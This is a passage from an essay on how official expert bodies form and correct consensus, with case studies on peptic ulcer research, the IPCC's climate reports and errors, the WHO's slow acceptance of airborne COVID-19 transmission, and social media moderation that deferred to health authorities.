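Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American specialist, published a study of 1,180 people that found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method was unsuitable for detecting *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers. According to the usual account, the study persuaded the whole field to drop the bacterial theory for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium. They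 later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether the bacterial theory of ulcers still had much support for Palmer to end. They searched 162 English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Of these, 145 mentioned acid. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in detail.

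The theory had had problems for decades. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their results. One of these early researchers, Edward Rosenow, thought that infections spread to the stomach from places like the teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the source. Meanwhile, surgeons had found that cutting a nerve that controls acid seemed to work, and many doctors had come to blame stress.

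This evidence makes it unlikely that Palmer's study caused the change. The search covered only one database and began in 1943, so it can't show exactly when or why researchers lost interest. Radomski and colleagues argue that other historical examples of Zollman's effect may be hard to find, partly because a widely read mistake also attracts more critics. Critics don't always succeed, though, since two researchers had already warned that Palmer's method was unsuitable, and he used it despite citing their paper.

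### Less communication, or more patience?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that Zollman's effect appears only when the question is very hard to answer. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Among 1,000 patients, the new treatment would cure one more than the old on average, while luck alone typically changes the total by about 16. With ten scientists, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

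The circle also helped less as the groups grew, and its slowness became a serious problem. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the circle found the better treatment every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. If each round lasted a month, the circle would take about 165 years and the connected group less than two.

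Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, and it grew stronger when each scientist treated fewer patients per round. Zollman's warning is therefore most relevant to small fields that run small studies of small differences. More communication helps in other models, such as one where scientists sometimes try the treatment they think is worse, and another where biased members try to persuade the others. The second model is relevant to capture, because it is harder for a few interested parties to mislead scientists who hear from many colleagues.

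Restricting communication is also an odd remedy when data are scarce, because scientists most need each other's results then. Rosenstock and colleagues preferred to let everyone see all the data but require more data before the field accepts or rejects a treatment. It also helps if some scientists keep testing the less promising option.

A central body could apply either remedy, for example by paying for another trial of a treatment that has had a couple of disappointing results. It would not need to know which treatment was better, so Polanyi's argument about scattered knowledge is weaker here than against planners who try to choose the best option in advance. But if the same body told every doctor to go back to the old treatment, it would immediately produce the outcome that bad luck produced among Zollman's four researchers, and nobody would be collecting the evidence that could show it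 was wrong.

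## The UN climate panel: an official consensus that mostly works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is probably the best argument for having an official body that states what experts agree on. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988 to tell governments what researchers know about climate change. Its members are governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports. Every five to eight years they assess published research, without doing new research for the panel, and write three long reports on the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it.

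### How a report is made

Governments first agree on an outline, and some try to steer it. *Governmental approval*, a chapter on the panel's procedures, describes objections from some oil-producing countries, which wanted to keep terms such as "fossil fuel" out of the discussion. Governments and observer organisations, including some universities, then nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses among them. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, the bureau should look for a range of scientific views and a mix of newcomers and veterans, and should normally include at least two authors from developing countries.

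For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors drew on about 14,000 publications, according to an IPCC infographic. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. That report received 78,007 comments, including 3,158 from the governments' final review of the summary, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The authors have to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the panel publishes the drafts, comments and answers with the finished report.

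Anyone can become a reviewer by declaring their own expertise, so the IPCC (2024) warns that having been a reviewer is not a qualification. This openness does little harm because comments aren't counted as votes. A retired engineer who spots a wrong unit can get it corrected, and if a thousand people send in the same bad argument, they can all get the same answer.

Governments have the most power over the roughly 30-page summary for policymakers, which they approve line by line in a meeting with the authors. They accept the 2,500 pages of chapters only as a whole. The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, so governments can't easily insert a falsehood, but they can still leave out something true. In Berlin in 2014, they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the full report, where few politicians would see them.

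The authors then adjust the chapters to match the approved summary. The rules allow only changes needed for consistency, not a rewrite of the science by diplomats, and many of the changes are trivial. The IPCC's list of changes to the first chapter of its 2021 report includes replacing "obscure or intensify" with "mask or enhance".

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later. But the summary includes only sentences that both oil exporters and low-lying island states will accept. Their agreement is good evidence that the summary doesn't exaggerate, but weaker evidence that it is complete.

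### What "very likely" means

The panel's authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of two of the panel's summaries, lists them as follows.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
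| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. The 2021 estimate of climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, uses both scales. The panel's best estimate was 3°C, and it thought the true figure was very likely between 2°C and 5°C. It had high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one, meaning it had better grounds for ruling out a small warming than a very large one.

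The vocabulary also makes it easy to see when the panel changes its mind. In 2001 it said humans had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It raised "likely" to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

Readers don't always understand the terms as the panel intends. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the 2007 report, and the participants typically took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%. Printing the number beside the term reduced the misunderstanding.

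### Checking the warming forecasts

A novice who can't judge a climate model can still check the panel's old forecasts against measured temperatures. In 1990 the panel projected that if emissions continued as usual, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade (with a range of 0.2 to 0.5). It has since warmed by a little over 0.2°C per decade, near the bottom of that range. In 2007 the panel projected about 0.2°C per decade for the next two decades, and warming has been somewhat faster.

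The 1990 estimate was too high largely because the panel expected people to emit more greenhouse gases than they did. For example, countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, which also trap heat. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the panel's first four reports. Ten matched the measured warming, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for the difference between expected and actual greenhouse gases and other influences.

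The correction is a fair way to test the physics, because physicists can't predict treaties. But a government planning for 2020 also needed accurate emissions forecasts, so 10 out of 17 is the more relevant score for it. That is still a much better record than a novice can find for most experts who forecast decades ahead.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The panel's most famous mistake was in its 2007 report on the effects of climate change. The chapter on Asia included a claim that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that quickly.

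The panel's 2007 report took its 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers from a report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article quoting an Indian glaciologist. No published study supported the date. It may have been a misprint of 2350, the year by which a Russian hydrologist had estimated in 1996 that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink drastically. Lord Dorwin's archaeology in Foundation had the same weakness, because each author relied on an earlier one and nobody went to look at the sites.

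Reviewers had a chance to stop the claim. The published comments show that the Japanese government asked how certain it was and another reviewer pointed to evidence that some glaciers in the region were growing, but the claim stayed in. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper disputing that the glaciers were retreating unusually fast, and the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The Canadian glaciologist Graham Cogley then traced the date to its sources, and in January 2010 the panel admitted that the claim was poorly substantiated. The claim had stood for almost three years, though it was never in the governments' summary, and the glacier specialists who wrote the physical science report had not made it.

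The panel and the UN asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall, but that authors had expressed high confidence in some claims with little evidence and had not always handled reviewers' comments or unpublished sources carefully enough. It recommended a policy on conflicts of interest and a stronger role for review editors, who check that a chapter's authors have dealt with the comments. Hicks and Ward, in an account of how the panel's reports are written, note that the panel made a number of improvements as a result.

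One of these was a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report an error, and the current heads of the relevant working group and its bureau decide whether to act. If they act but the original authors deny the mistake, others examine it, including, if necessary, at least three experts who had no part in the report. If the disagreement continues, the panel publishes a "Contested Erratum" describing the alleged error and stating that it is unresolved. This last step is unusually honest for an official body. The weak point is the first step, because the working group can close a case by agreeing that nothing needs doing, and the person who complained cannot appeal under the procedure. They can still publish the complaint in a journal, as Cogley did.

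### Sea level and the cost of agreement

A body that reports what experts agree on can also mislead people by being too cautious. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, and in 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The top of the range had fallen by a third, although nobody had shown that the danger was smaller. The 2007 report left out any further acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the available models could not simulate it. The report stated this openly, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have been falsely reassured.

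Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the search for agreement draws attention to the expected outcome and away from the extremes. In the panel's early years, governments mostly needed to know whether scientists agreed that there was a problem. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought that once governments knew this, a full account of the uncertainty mattered more.

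Suppose ten experts all think the sea will probably rise by 30 to 80 centimetres. Seven of them put the chance of a rise above 150 centimetres at 1%, and three put it at 20%. The average is 6.7%, or about one in 15, which would worry anyone building a nuclear power station on the coast. But if the ten may publish only what they all accept, they will give the range of 30 to 80 centimetres and perhaps add that a much larger rise is possible. The three may be wrong, but the builder still needs to know that some experts put the chance as high as 20%.

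Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, blamed scientific culture as well as the panel's procedures. Scientists value restraint and fear being called alarmists, so they lean towards what the paper called "the side of least drama". Sea level fits this pattern, but the panel's first warming estimate was too high, and its claim about the glaciers was extremely dramatic. The argument works best for dangers that scientists understand poorly, where the cautious choice is to leave a number out and readers then treat it as zero.

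By 2021 the panel had changed its approach. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists don't understand the ice sheets well enough. The panel had low confidence in the higher figure but published it anyway. It called such risks "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", a category that includes events whose probability is not well known. Coastal engineers still have to decide how much weight to give the two-metre figure, but they now know about it.

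### The Climate Working Group

Other critics think the panel exaggerates. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five scientists who shared this view to form the Climate Working Group. One of them, John Christy, had been a lead author of the panel's 2001 report. In July they published a review in which they accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the harm was probably smaller than most scientists believed. They wrote that many climate models simulate warming that is too fast, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term increase, that extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow, and that researchers rely too heavily on a scenario with implausibly high emissions.

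Some of this was right, and the panel had already published it. Its 2021 report described the highest emissions scenarios as unlikely and gave less weight to models that projected warming too fast. But more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied in over 400 pages that the group had repeatedly chosen evidence that suited its case. Hausfather complained that the group had used one chart from his study of past projections to cast doubt on models, while ignoring the study's main finding that the models had done well. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that there was stronger evidence than in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger Americans.

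An official review by dissenters could be useful, as in Kantrowitz's proposal to have rival experts cross-examine each other, but Wright's group faced no opposing team. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), Wright chose its members shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment. In June 2025 the health secretary likewise replaced a whole committee of vaccine advisers.

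Two environmental organisations sued. American law requires the government's advisory committees to be fairly balanced and to follow rules on meetings and records. The government argued that the group was exempt because it had only exchanged facts with officials. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the court rejected this argument in September 2025, finding that the group had given policy advice and had not merely reviewed the literature. In January 2026 the court ordered the government to name the federal employees who had commented on the draft. The IPCC would have published such names without a lawsuit. The court then formally declared that the law had applied to the group. These rulings did not settle whether the five scientists were right about the climate.

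### A panel that governments can starve

President Trump ordered the United States out of the panel on 7 January 2026, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The order covered 66 organisations, many of which the White House accused of promoting "radical climate policies", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The panel has no formal procedure for leaving, so in practice the order means that the government no longer attends meetings, nominates authors or contributes money, all of which it had already stopped doing in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal calculates that the United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

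American scientists have kept contributing to the panel's work. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions working on the next reports. The US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, a network of universities, nominates experts directly, and charities help pay for travel.

The remaining governments have caused more trouble. They must agree by consensus on the panel's timetable and budget, and in October 2026 they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on when to publish the next three reports. Many want all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal in wanting some published later. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December the governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until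 March. Robert Vautard, who helps to lead the work on physical science, said the panel could continue only "under very difficult conditions". Even if they cannot change the findings, a few governments that dislike them can delay publication until after the decision the reports were meant to inform.

### Who may contradict the panel

People tend to discover the panel's mistakes because outsiders can see how the authors reached a conclusion, and because a new group of authors can revise it in the next report. More than half of those chosen for the 2021–22 reports had never worked on one before. The panel's numerical forecasts also help because anyone can check them later.

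Outsiders are also free to act on what they find. The panel summarises research but doesn't decide who may do it. It can't dismiss a professor, close a laboratory or stop a journal from printing a correction. Cogley didn't need permission to investigate the glacier claim, whereas a Soviet biologist who investigated Lysenko's claims after 1948 risked losing his laboratory. Christy kept his university post despite disagreeing with the panel's conclusions for decades.

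The panel has some indirect influence over research. Climate modellers run the same few emissions scenarios, partly so that the panel can compare their results, and for years many researchers treated the highest-emissions scenario as the normal course of events. Thousands of studies could therefore share one doubtful assumption without anyone ordering them to. Researchers challenged that assumption in ordinary journals, and the panel took up the criticism in 2021.

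## The World Health Organization and airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. In its graphic *FACT CHECK* (2020), it said the virus travels mainly in droplets "too heavy to hang in the air", and told people to stay a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces. Most researchers now accept that people often catch COVID-19 by breathing in virus floating in the air. The WHO first said so plainly in December 2021, on one page of its website.

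Like the climate panel, the WHO can't dismiss scientists or stop them from publishing, and there is little sign that outside interests had captured it. Its staff believed what they wrote and were responding to a real rumour. According to Rappler, a graphic was circulating with the claim that the virus stayed in the air for eight hours, so everyone had to wear a mask everywhere.

The WHO was more careful with professionals. In a scientific brief published the next day, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), it wrote that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission, that such transmission might occur during procedures such as inserting a breathing tube, and that more studies were needed. It also noted that the American and European disease control agencies recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. Its message to the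 public had left out these qualifications and turned a lack of reported airborne transmission into a statement that the virus was not airborne.

### Droplets and aerosols

People give off wet particles of all sizes when they breathe, talk, cough or sing. The largest fall after a short distance. The smallest, called aerosols, drift around a room like cigarette smoke. The WHO put the boundary between the two at about 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), but it should be nearer 100.

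According to *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021), a 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air. Falling speed is roughly proportional to the square of the diameter, so a 100-micron particle falls about 400 times as fast and lands within about five seconds. A 10-micron particle, which the WHO would have called a droplet, takes seven or eight minutes. In that time, even a draught of five centimetres a second would carry it more than 20 metres.

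The two theories led to different advice.

| | If droplets matter most | If aerosols matter most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | One or two metres gives good protection | Distance helps, but not enough in a stuffy room |
| Masks for the public | Useful at close range | Useful indoors at any distance, and a close fit matters |
| Masks for health workers | Surgical masks for most care | Respirators, which seal against the face and filter the air |
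| Ventilation | Makes little difference | One of the main defences |
| Cleaning and plastic screens | Worth the money | Mostly wasted, and screens may make things worse |

Keeping apart helps whether the virus spreads by droplets or aerosols, because aerosols are also densest near the person breathing them out. Even in its graphic, the WHO warned that people within a metre could catch the virus by breathing it in.

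### How the mistake got into the textbooks

For most of history, people blamed epidemics on bad air. Nineteenth-century scientists found that dirty water spread cholera and mosquitoes spread malaria, and airborne infection began to look like a superstition. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the modern resistance to Charles Chapin, an American health official who wrote an influential textbook in 1910. Several of these researchers had publicly disagreed with the WHO, so they are not neutral historians, but they quote Chapin at length.

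Chapin found no good evidence that common diseases spread through the air, and concluded that doctors could discard the idea. He also complained that he couldn't teach people to avoid contact with the sick while they believed the air was infecting them. This gave him a reason to want people to reject airborne spread, but it wasn't evidence against it. He also wrongly assumed that if people mostly infect those close to them, large droplets must be responsible.

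Alexander Langmuir, who ran epidemiology at the American disease control agency from 1949, made the same mistake with data. He and his colleagues had expected that spacing soldiers further apart in barracks would reduce illness if droplets spread it, but not if it was airborne. Illness fell, and they took this as support for droplets. But spacing would reduce illness under either theory, so the result did not favor one over the other.

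The engineer William Wells had worked out the 100-micron boundary in 1934. He and his colleagues later piped air from a tuberculosis ward to about 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month caught the disease, while none did in a second group whose air was first treated with germ-killing ultraviolet light. After they published the results in 1962, tuberculosis became the first important disease in modern times that doctors accepted as airborne. Doctors did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s.

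Randall and colleagues traced the 5-micron figure through decades of citations. Many authors gave no source, and others cited Wells's 1934 work, which doesn't contain it. The number seems to come from studies of dust in the 1930s and 1940s, which found that only particles up to about 5 microns reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Tuberculosis has to get that far to infect someone. While tuberculosis was the only accepted airborne disease, writers apparently confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. Randall and colleagues found no document in which anyone explicitly did this, so this part of the explanation is an inference. COVID-19 can also start in the nose and throat, so the deep-lung limit would have been the wrong test for it anyway.

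### The choir and the restaurant

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale in Washington State rehearsed for two and a half hours, and one of them had cold-like symptoms. *Finding the infectious dose for COVID-19 by applying an airborne-transmission model* reports that tests confirmed 32 infections. Including probable cases and the original patient, 53 of the 61 had the disease.

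American officials thought that droplets or shared objects could explain this. But according to *Transmission of Respiratory Viral Diseases to Health Care Workers*, a later analysis found that too few singers had been close enough to the first patient, or had touched the same things. It calculated that aerosols could explain the outbreak if the patient gave off about 970 "quanta" of virus an hour. One quantum is the dose that infects 63% of the people who inhale it. If everyone inhales D quanta, the share who become infected is

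1 − e^(−D)

At the rehearsal, 52 of the other 60 singers (87%) fell ill, which corresponds to a dose of about two quanta each. The formula predicts about 38 cases if better ventilation had halved the dose, and about 24 at a quarter of the dose.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some emission rate will fit almost any single outbreak. Checking whether similar rates explain different outbreaks is a better test, but still a loose one, since some people give off far more virus than others.

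An outbreak at a restaurant in Guangzhou provided better evidence. Ten people from three families at neighbouring tables caught the virus, some as far as 4.6 metres from the first patient. *COVID-19: the case for aerosol transmission* describes how investigators used smoke and computer simulations to show that the air conditioning had recirculated the air around those three tables. The room got at most about one litre of fresh air per second per person. Nobody outside the pocket of recirculated air became infected, including the waiters, and security video showed no close contact that could explain the cases.

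In Berlin, 58 of 65 members of one choir caught the virus, but only 10 of 42 in another. *Analysis of two choir outbreaks acting in concert* estimated that the air in the first room had held about eight times as many particles from infected singers as the air in the second. Guests in quarantine hotels also infected people they had never met. In August 2021, Wang and colleagues suggested in *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* that airborne spread might be the main route for COVID-19 and several other diseases.

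### A letter from 239 scientists

In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health agencies to recognise airborne transmission. Benedetta Allegranzi, who led the WHO's work on infection control, answered at a press conference that evidence was emerging but was "not definitive" (KPBS, 2020). Two days later, the WHO published a new brief, which concluded that aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out", but that droplets and contaminated objects could also explain outbreaks there (quoted in AIHA's *WHO Considers Potential of Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Indoor Settings*).

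After that the WHO changed its advice in small steps, which Jimenez and colleagues list. In November 2020 it began to promote ventilation without explaining why. Ventilation is of little use against anything except airborne virus. On 30 April 2021 the WHO accepted that aerosols were important, but didn't use the word "airborne". Around then, a senior official told an interviewer that the WHO was promoting ventilation because the virus could be airborne, and that it was avoiding the word. On the December 2021 web page, the WHO finally stated that "aerosol" and "airborne" transmission meant the same thing. It did not publicise any of these changes as loudly as the original claim.

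In April 2024 the WHO published a report on terminology agreed with the disease control agencies of Africa, China, Europe and the United States. It replaced "droplets" and "aerosols" with a single term, "infectious respiratory particles", and dropped the 5-micron boundary. People can inhale these particles at any distance, or the particles can land directly on their eyes, nose or mouth. The WHO added that calling a disease airborne in this sense did not oblige hospitals to take full airborne precautions.

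### Why the correction took so long

The WHO's infection control committee included several experts on handwashing but none on airborne disease, according to Randall and colleagues. It had no physicists or engineers who study aerosols, the kind of experts in neighbouring fields whom Polanyi relied on to catch a field's mistakes. A month after the open letter, members of a WHO expert group published *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators* (Conly, Seto and colleagues, 2020), in which they still argued that the virus did not spread through the air to any significant extent.

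The WHO also demanded more proof of airborne transmission than of droplet transmission. It commissioned a review of airborne transmission that considered only whether researchers had collected live virus from the air. Jimenez and colleagues point out that nobody had done this for measles or chickenpox, which everyone accepts as airborne. They found no comparable review of the evidence for droplets, although an earlier literature search had found no direct evidence that any disease spread through large droplets. In July 2020 the WHO asked whether droplets could explain the choir and restaurant outbreaks, but it had never asked whether aerosols could explain the cases it had attributed to droplets.

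Asking for more proof of a surprising claim can be reasonable, but airborne spread was surprising only because it contradicted the textbooks, which were based on Chapin's mistake.

How much evidence is enough also depends on how much harm the advice would do if it turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose that telling people to open windows does 1 unit of harm if the virus is not airborne and prevents 20 units if it is. The advice is worth giving once the chance of airborne spread passes 1 in 21, or about 5%. If sending respirators to every ward would also prevent 20 units, but would do 10 units of harm if the virus is not airborne because respirators are scarce, the threshold for that advice is 10 in 30, or 33%. In hospitals, however, calling a disease "airborne" also means that staff need respirators and special rooms. An agency that gives both pieces of advice or neither, depending on whether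 it has used the word, will get one of them wrong whenever the probability is between 5% and 33%.

The WHO had called the claim misinformation, so accepting it would have been embarrassing. Governments would also have faced bills for ventilation and perhaps lawsuits from infected staff. Jimenez and colleagues quote one government's public health adviser, who said privately that officials needed an approach that would let them "save face". London's sanitary reformers were in a similar position in 1854, when John Snow argued that water spread cholera. They had been building sewers that emptied into the Thames, which supplied much of the city's drinking water, so accepting Snow's theory would have meant admitting that they had helped to spread the disease.

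### The WHO's defence

In March 2020 hospitals were running out of respirators. If the WHO had told every hospital to use them for all COVID-19 care, rich countries might have bought up the supply and left none for staff inserting breathing tubes in poorer countries. This was a good reason to ration respirators, but not to misdescribe the virus. The American and European agencies had already found an honest alternative, which the WHO described in its own brief. They recommended airborne precautions and accepted surgical masks where respirators ran short. CATA (2025), an alliance of British health workers' organisations, told the UK's public inquiry that worries about supply had been allowed to "contaminate" judgements about transmission. Opening windows, which also reduces airborne spread, required no scarce equipment.

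The WHO could also argue that the evidence was uncertain. The choir and restaurant investigations came out after its March statement, and the virus seemed much less contagious than measles, which is airborne. The second point is weaker, since tuberculosis is also airborne and is less contagious than COVID-19. It was also unclear how much respirators would help. In a trial of about 1,000 health workers that Mark Loeb and colleagues published in 2022, 10.5% of those with medical masks caught COVID-19, against 9.3% of those with respirators. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from respirators. This uncertainty would have justified the WHO in saying that it didn't know whether COVID-19 was airborne, but not in flatly denying it.

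Another defence is that false alarms do harm. People who think the air is deadly may panic, shun the sick or give up on precautions altogether, as Chapin also feared. But the WHO could have corrected the rumour about eight hours in the air without denying airborne spread. It was also raising a false alarm about surfaces, and people who understood aerosols would have known that parks were fairly safe. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said when she left the job in 2022 that the organization should have called the virus airborne much earlier.

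### Did it help to have several authorities?

Some national authorities acted sooner than the WHO. Chinese officials had warned of possible aerosol spread in closed spaces before the WHO's statement, M3 India reported at the time. In March 2020 Japan began telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, which is sensible advice for an airborne disease. Japan had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person that year than Britain or the United States, but many people there already wore masks in public, so the comparison doesn't show how much the advice helped.

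The benefit is easier to see in hospitals. In March 2020, an American nurse who wanted a respirator could cite national guidance, while a British nurse on an ordinary ward could not. But the CDC was little better than the WHO at informing the public. It acknowledged airborne spread on its website in September 2020, removed the statement three days later, and did not clearly accept airborne spread until May 2021.

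Having several authorities helped less than it might have because they tended to make the same errors. The WHO noted in its March brief that its advice matched guidelines in Australia, Canada and Britain. But experts in those countries had learned the same 5-micron rule as the WHO's experts, so their agreement added little evidence that the advice was correct.

Britain did not have to follow the WHO, as a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) pointed out, and some experts inside its government disagreed with the WHO. Barry Jones of CATA told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group advising the government's main scientific committee had warned of aerosols on 14 April 2020 and put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at 100 microns. He said that Public Health England later pressed for wider use of respirators. But a separate group wrote the hospital guidance, and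 Jones said the warnings were ignored. Meanwhile, some social media companies were removing posts that contradicted the WHO.

### What later reviews found

According to Byline Times (2023), an independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for the WHO in May 2021 criticised the delay in confirming that people could infect each other, but did not mention the mistake about aerosols. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in March 2026, was more direct, though it judged British guidance and not the WHO. It concluded that the first hospital guidance was "flawed" because it assumed contact transmission and did not properly consider airborne spread.

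In Trust the Evidence's *The SARS-CoV-2 Transmission Riddle* (2026), researchers whose review of airborne transmission the WHO originally funded argue that the evidence for the new consensus is still poor. They note that 54 studies found the virus's genetic material in air samples, but that these fragments don't prove the samples could infect anyone. They are right about that, but the case for airborne spread depends more on outbreaks like the one in Guangzhou, which critics would have to explain in some other way.

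The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2026), recommended that the body writing hospital guidance in the next pandemic include experts on how viruses spread, explain its reasoning, and guard against every plausible route until there is enough evidence to rule one out. This would correct both the membership of the committee and the unequal standard of proof. It would also be expensive. Public Health Wales (2026) told its board that the changes might require new training and different working practices, at a cost it could not yet estimate. If the next virus spreads mostly by touch, hospitals would spend money on respirators they didn't need. The new body would also have to decide when the evidence against a route is sufficient, and it could decide too early, as Chapin did about airborne spread in 1910.

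## Social media: from enforcing official positions to notes written by users

In April 2020 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything against the WHO's recommendations "would be a violation of our policy", according to Gigafact's *Does YouTube consider World Health Organization health advice its content moderation*. YouTube added a page on COVID-19 misinformation to its rules on 20 May, according to its own log (YouTube, 2020). The policy barred videos that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. In October the company extended it to vaccines, banning, for example, claims that they cause infertility, but still allowing people to discuss "broad concerns", according to a Reuters article republished by the World Economic Forum (2020). By then YouTube had removed about 200,000 videos, a figure that one of its executives confirmed in testimony quoted by Raskin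 (2025), a Democratic congressman.

The WHO has no power to silence anyone, but YouTube gave it that power by using its advice about how to behave as a test of what people could say. As written, the rule applied to an engineer who explained in May 2020 that the virus was airborne, which the WHO was still disputing.

The companies had a reasonable argument for deferring to health authorities. Their moderators were novices in medicine and had far too many posts to investigate. Without an outside authority, the companies would have had to form their own medical opinions, which nobody had much reason to trust. They also said they were targeting dangerous claims. YouTube's policy referred to "a serious risk of egregious harm". According to Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Facebook removed claims that could lead to "imminent physical harm",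 such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. It left most other false claims up with a warning label and showed them to fewer people.

### How much harm did false claims do?

In an experiment with 8,000 people in Britain and the United States, Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed some of them false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In both countries, the share of this group who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by about six percentage points relative to the group that saw accurate information. But the participants had not chosen what to read, and someone who tells a survey they are less sure may still get the vaccine.

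Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2024) combined experiments like this with data on what Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that links flagged as false by fact-checkers did little damage, because few people saw them, and that unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines did about 46 times as much. One of the most viewed was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. The study suggests that even perfect enforcement against false claims would have left most of the harm in place. It doesn't show that Facebook's own efforts were pointless, since they may partly explain why so few people saw the flagged links.

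Enforcement was imperfect. Knuutila, Herasimenka and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-Related Misinformation on YouTube*, found 8,105 videos about the virus that had circulated on other social media before YouTube removed them. Where dates were available, YouTube had taken an average of 41 days to remove them. People had shared the videos almost 20 million times, mostly on Facebook, compared with 15 million shares for everything that five large news broadcasters had put on YouTube in the same months. Users uploaded one conspiracy film, *Plandemic*, at least 89 times. Another popular video had a title urging people to watch "before it gets deleted again".

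Because YouTube published only totals, the researchers had to collect more than a million links and check which no longer worked. They also counted a video as misinformation if YouTube had removed it for breaking its rules, so their study can't show how often YouTube removed something true.

### Facebook and the origin of the virus

On 8 February 2021 Facebook consulted the WHO and other health organisations, then added several claims to the list it would remove. These included claims that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured", that vaccines cause autism, and that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine. On 26 May it stopped removing the claim about the virus's origin, citing "ongoing investigations". President Joe Biden had announced the same day that he had ordered American intelligence agencies to look into the question again, including the possibility of a laboratory accident,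 according to Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man made* (2021).

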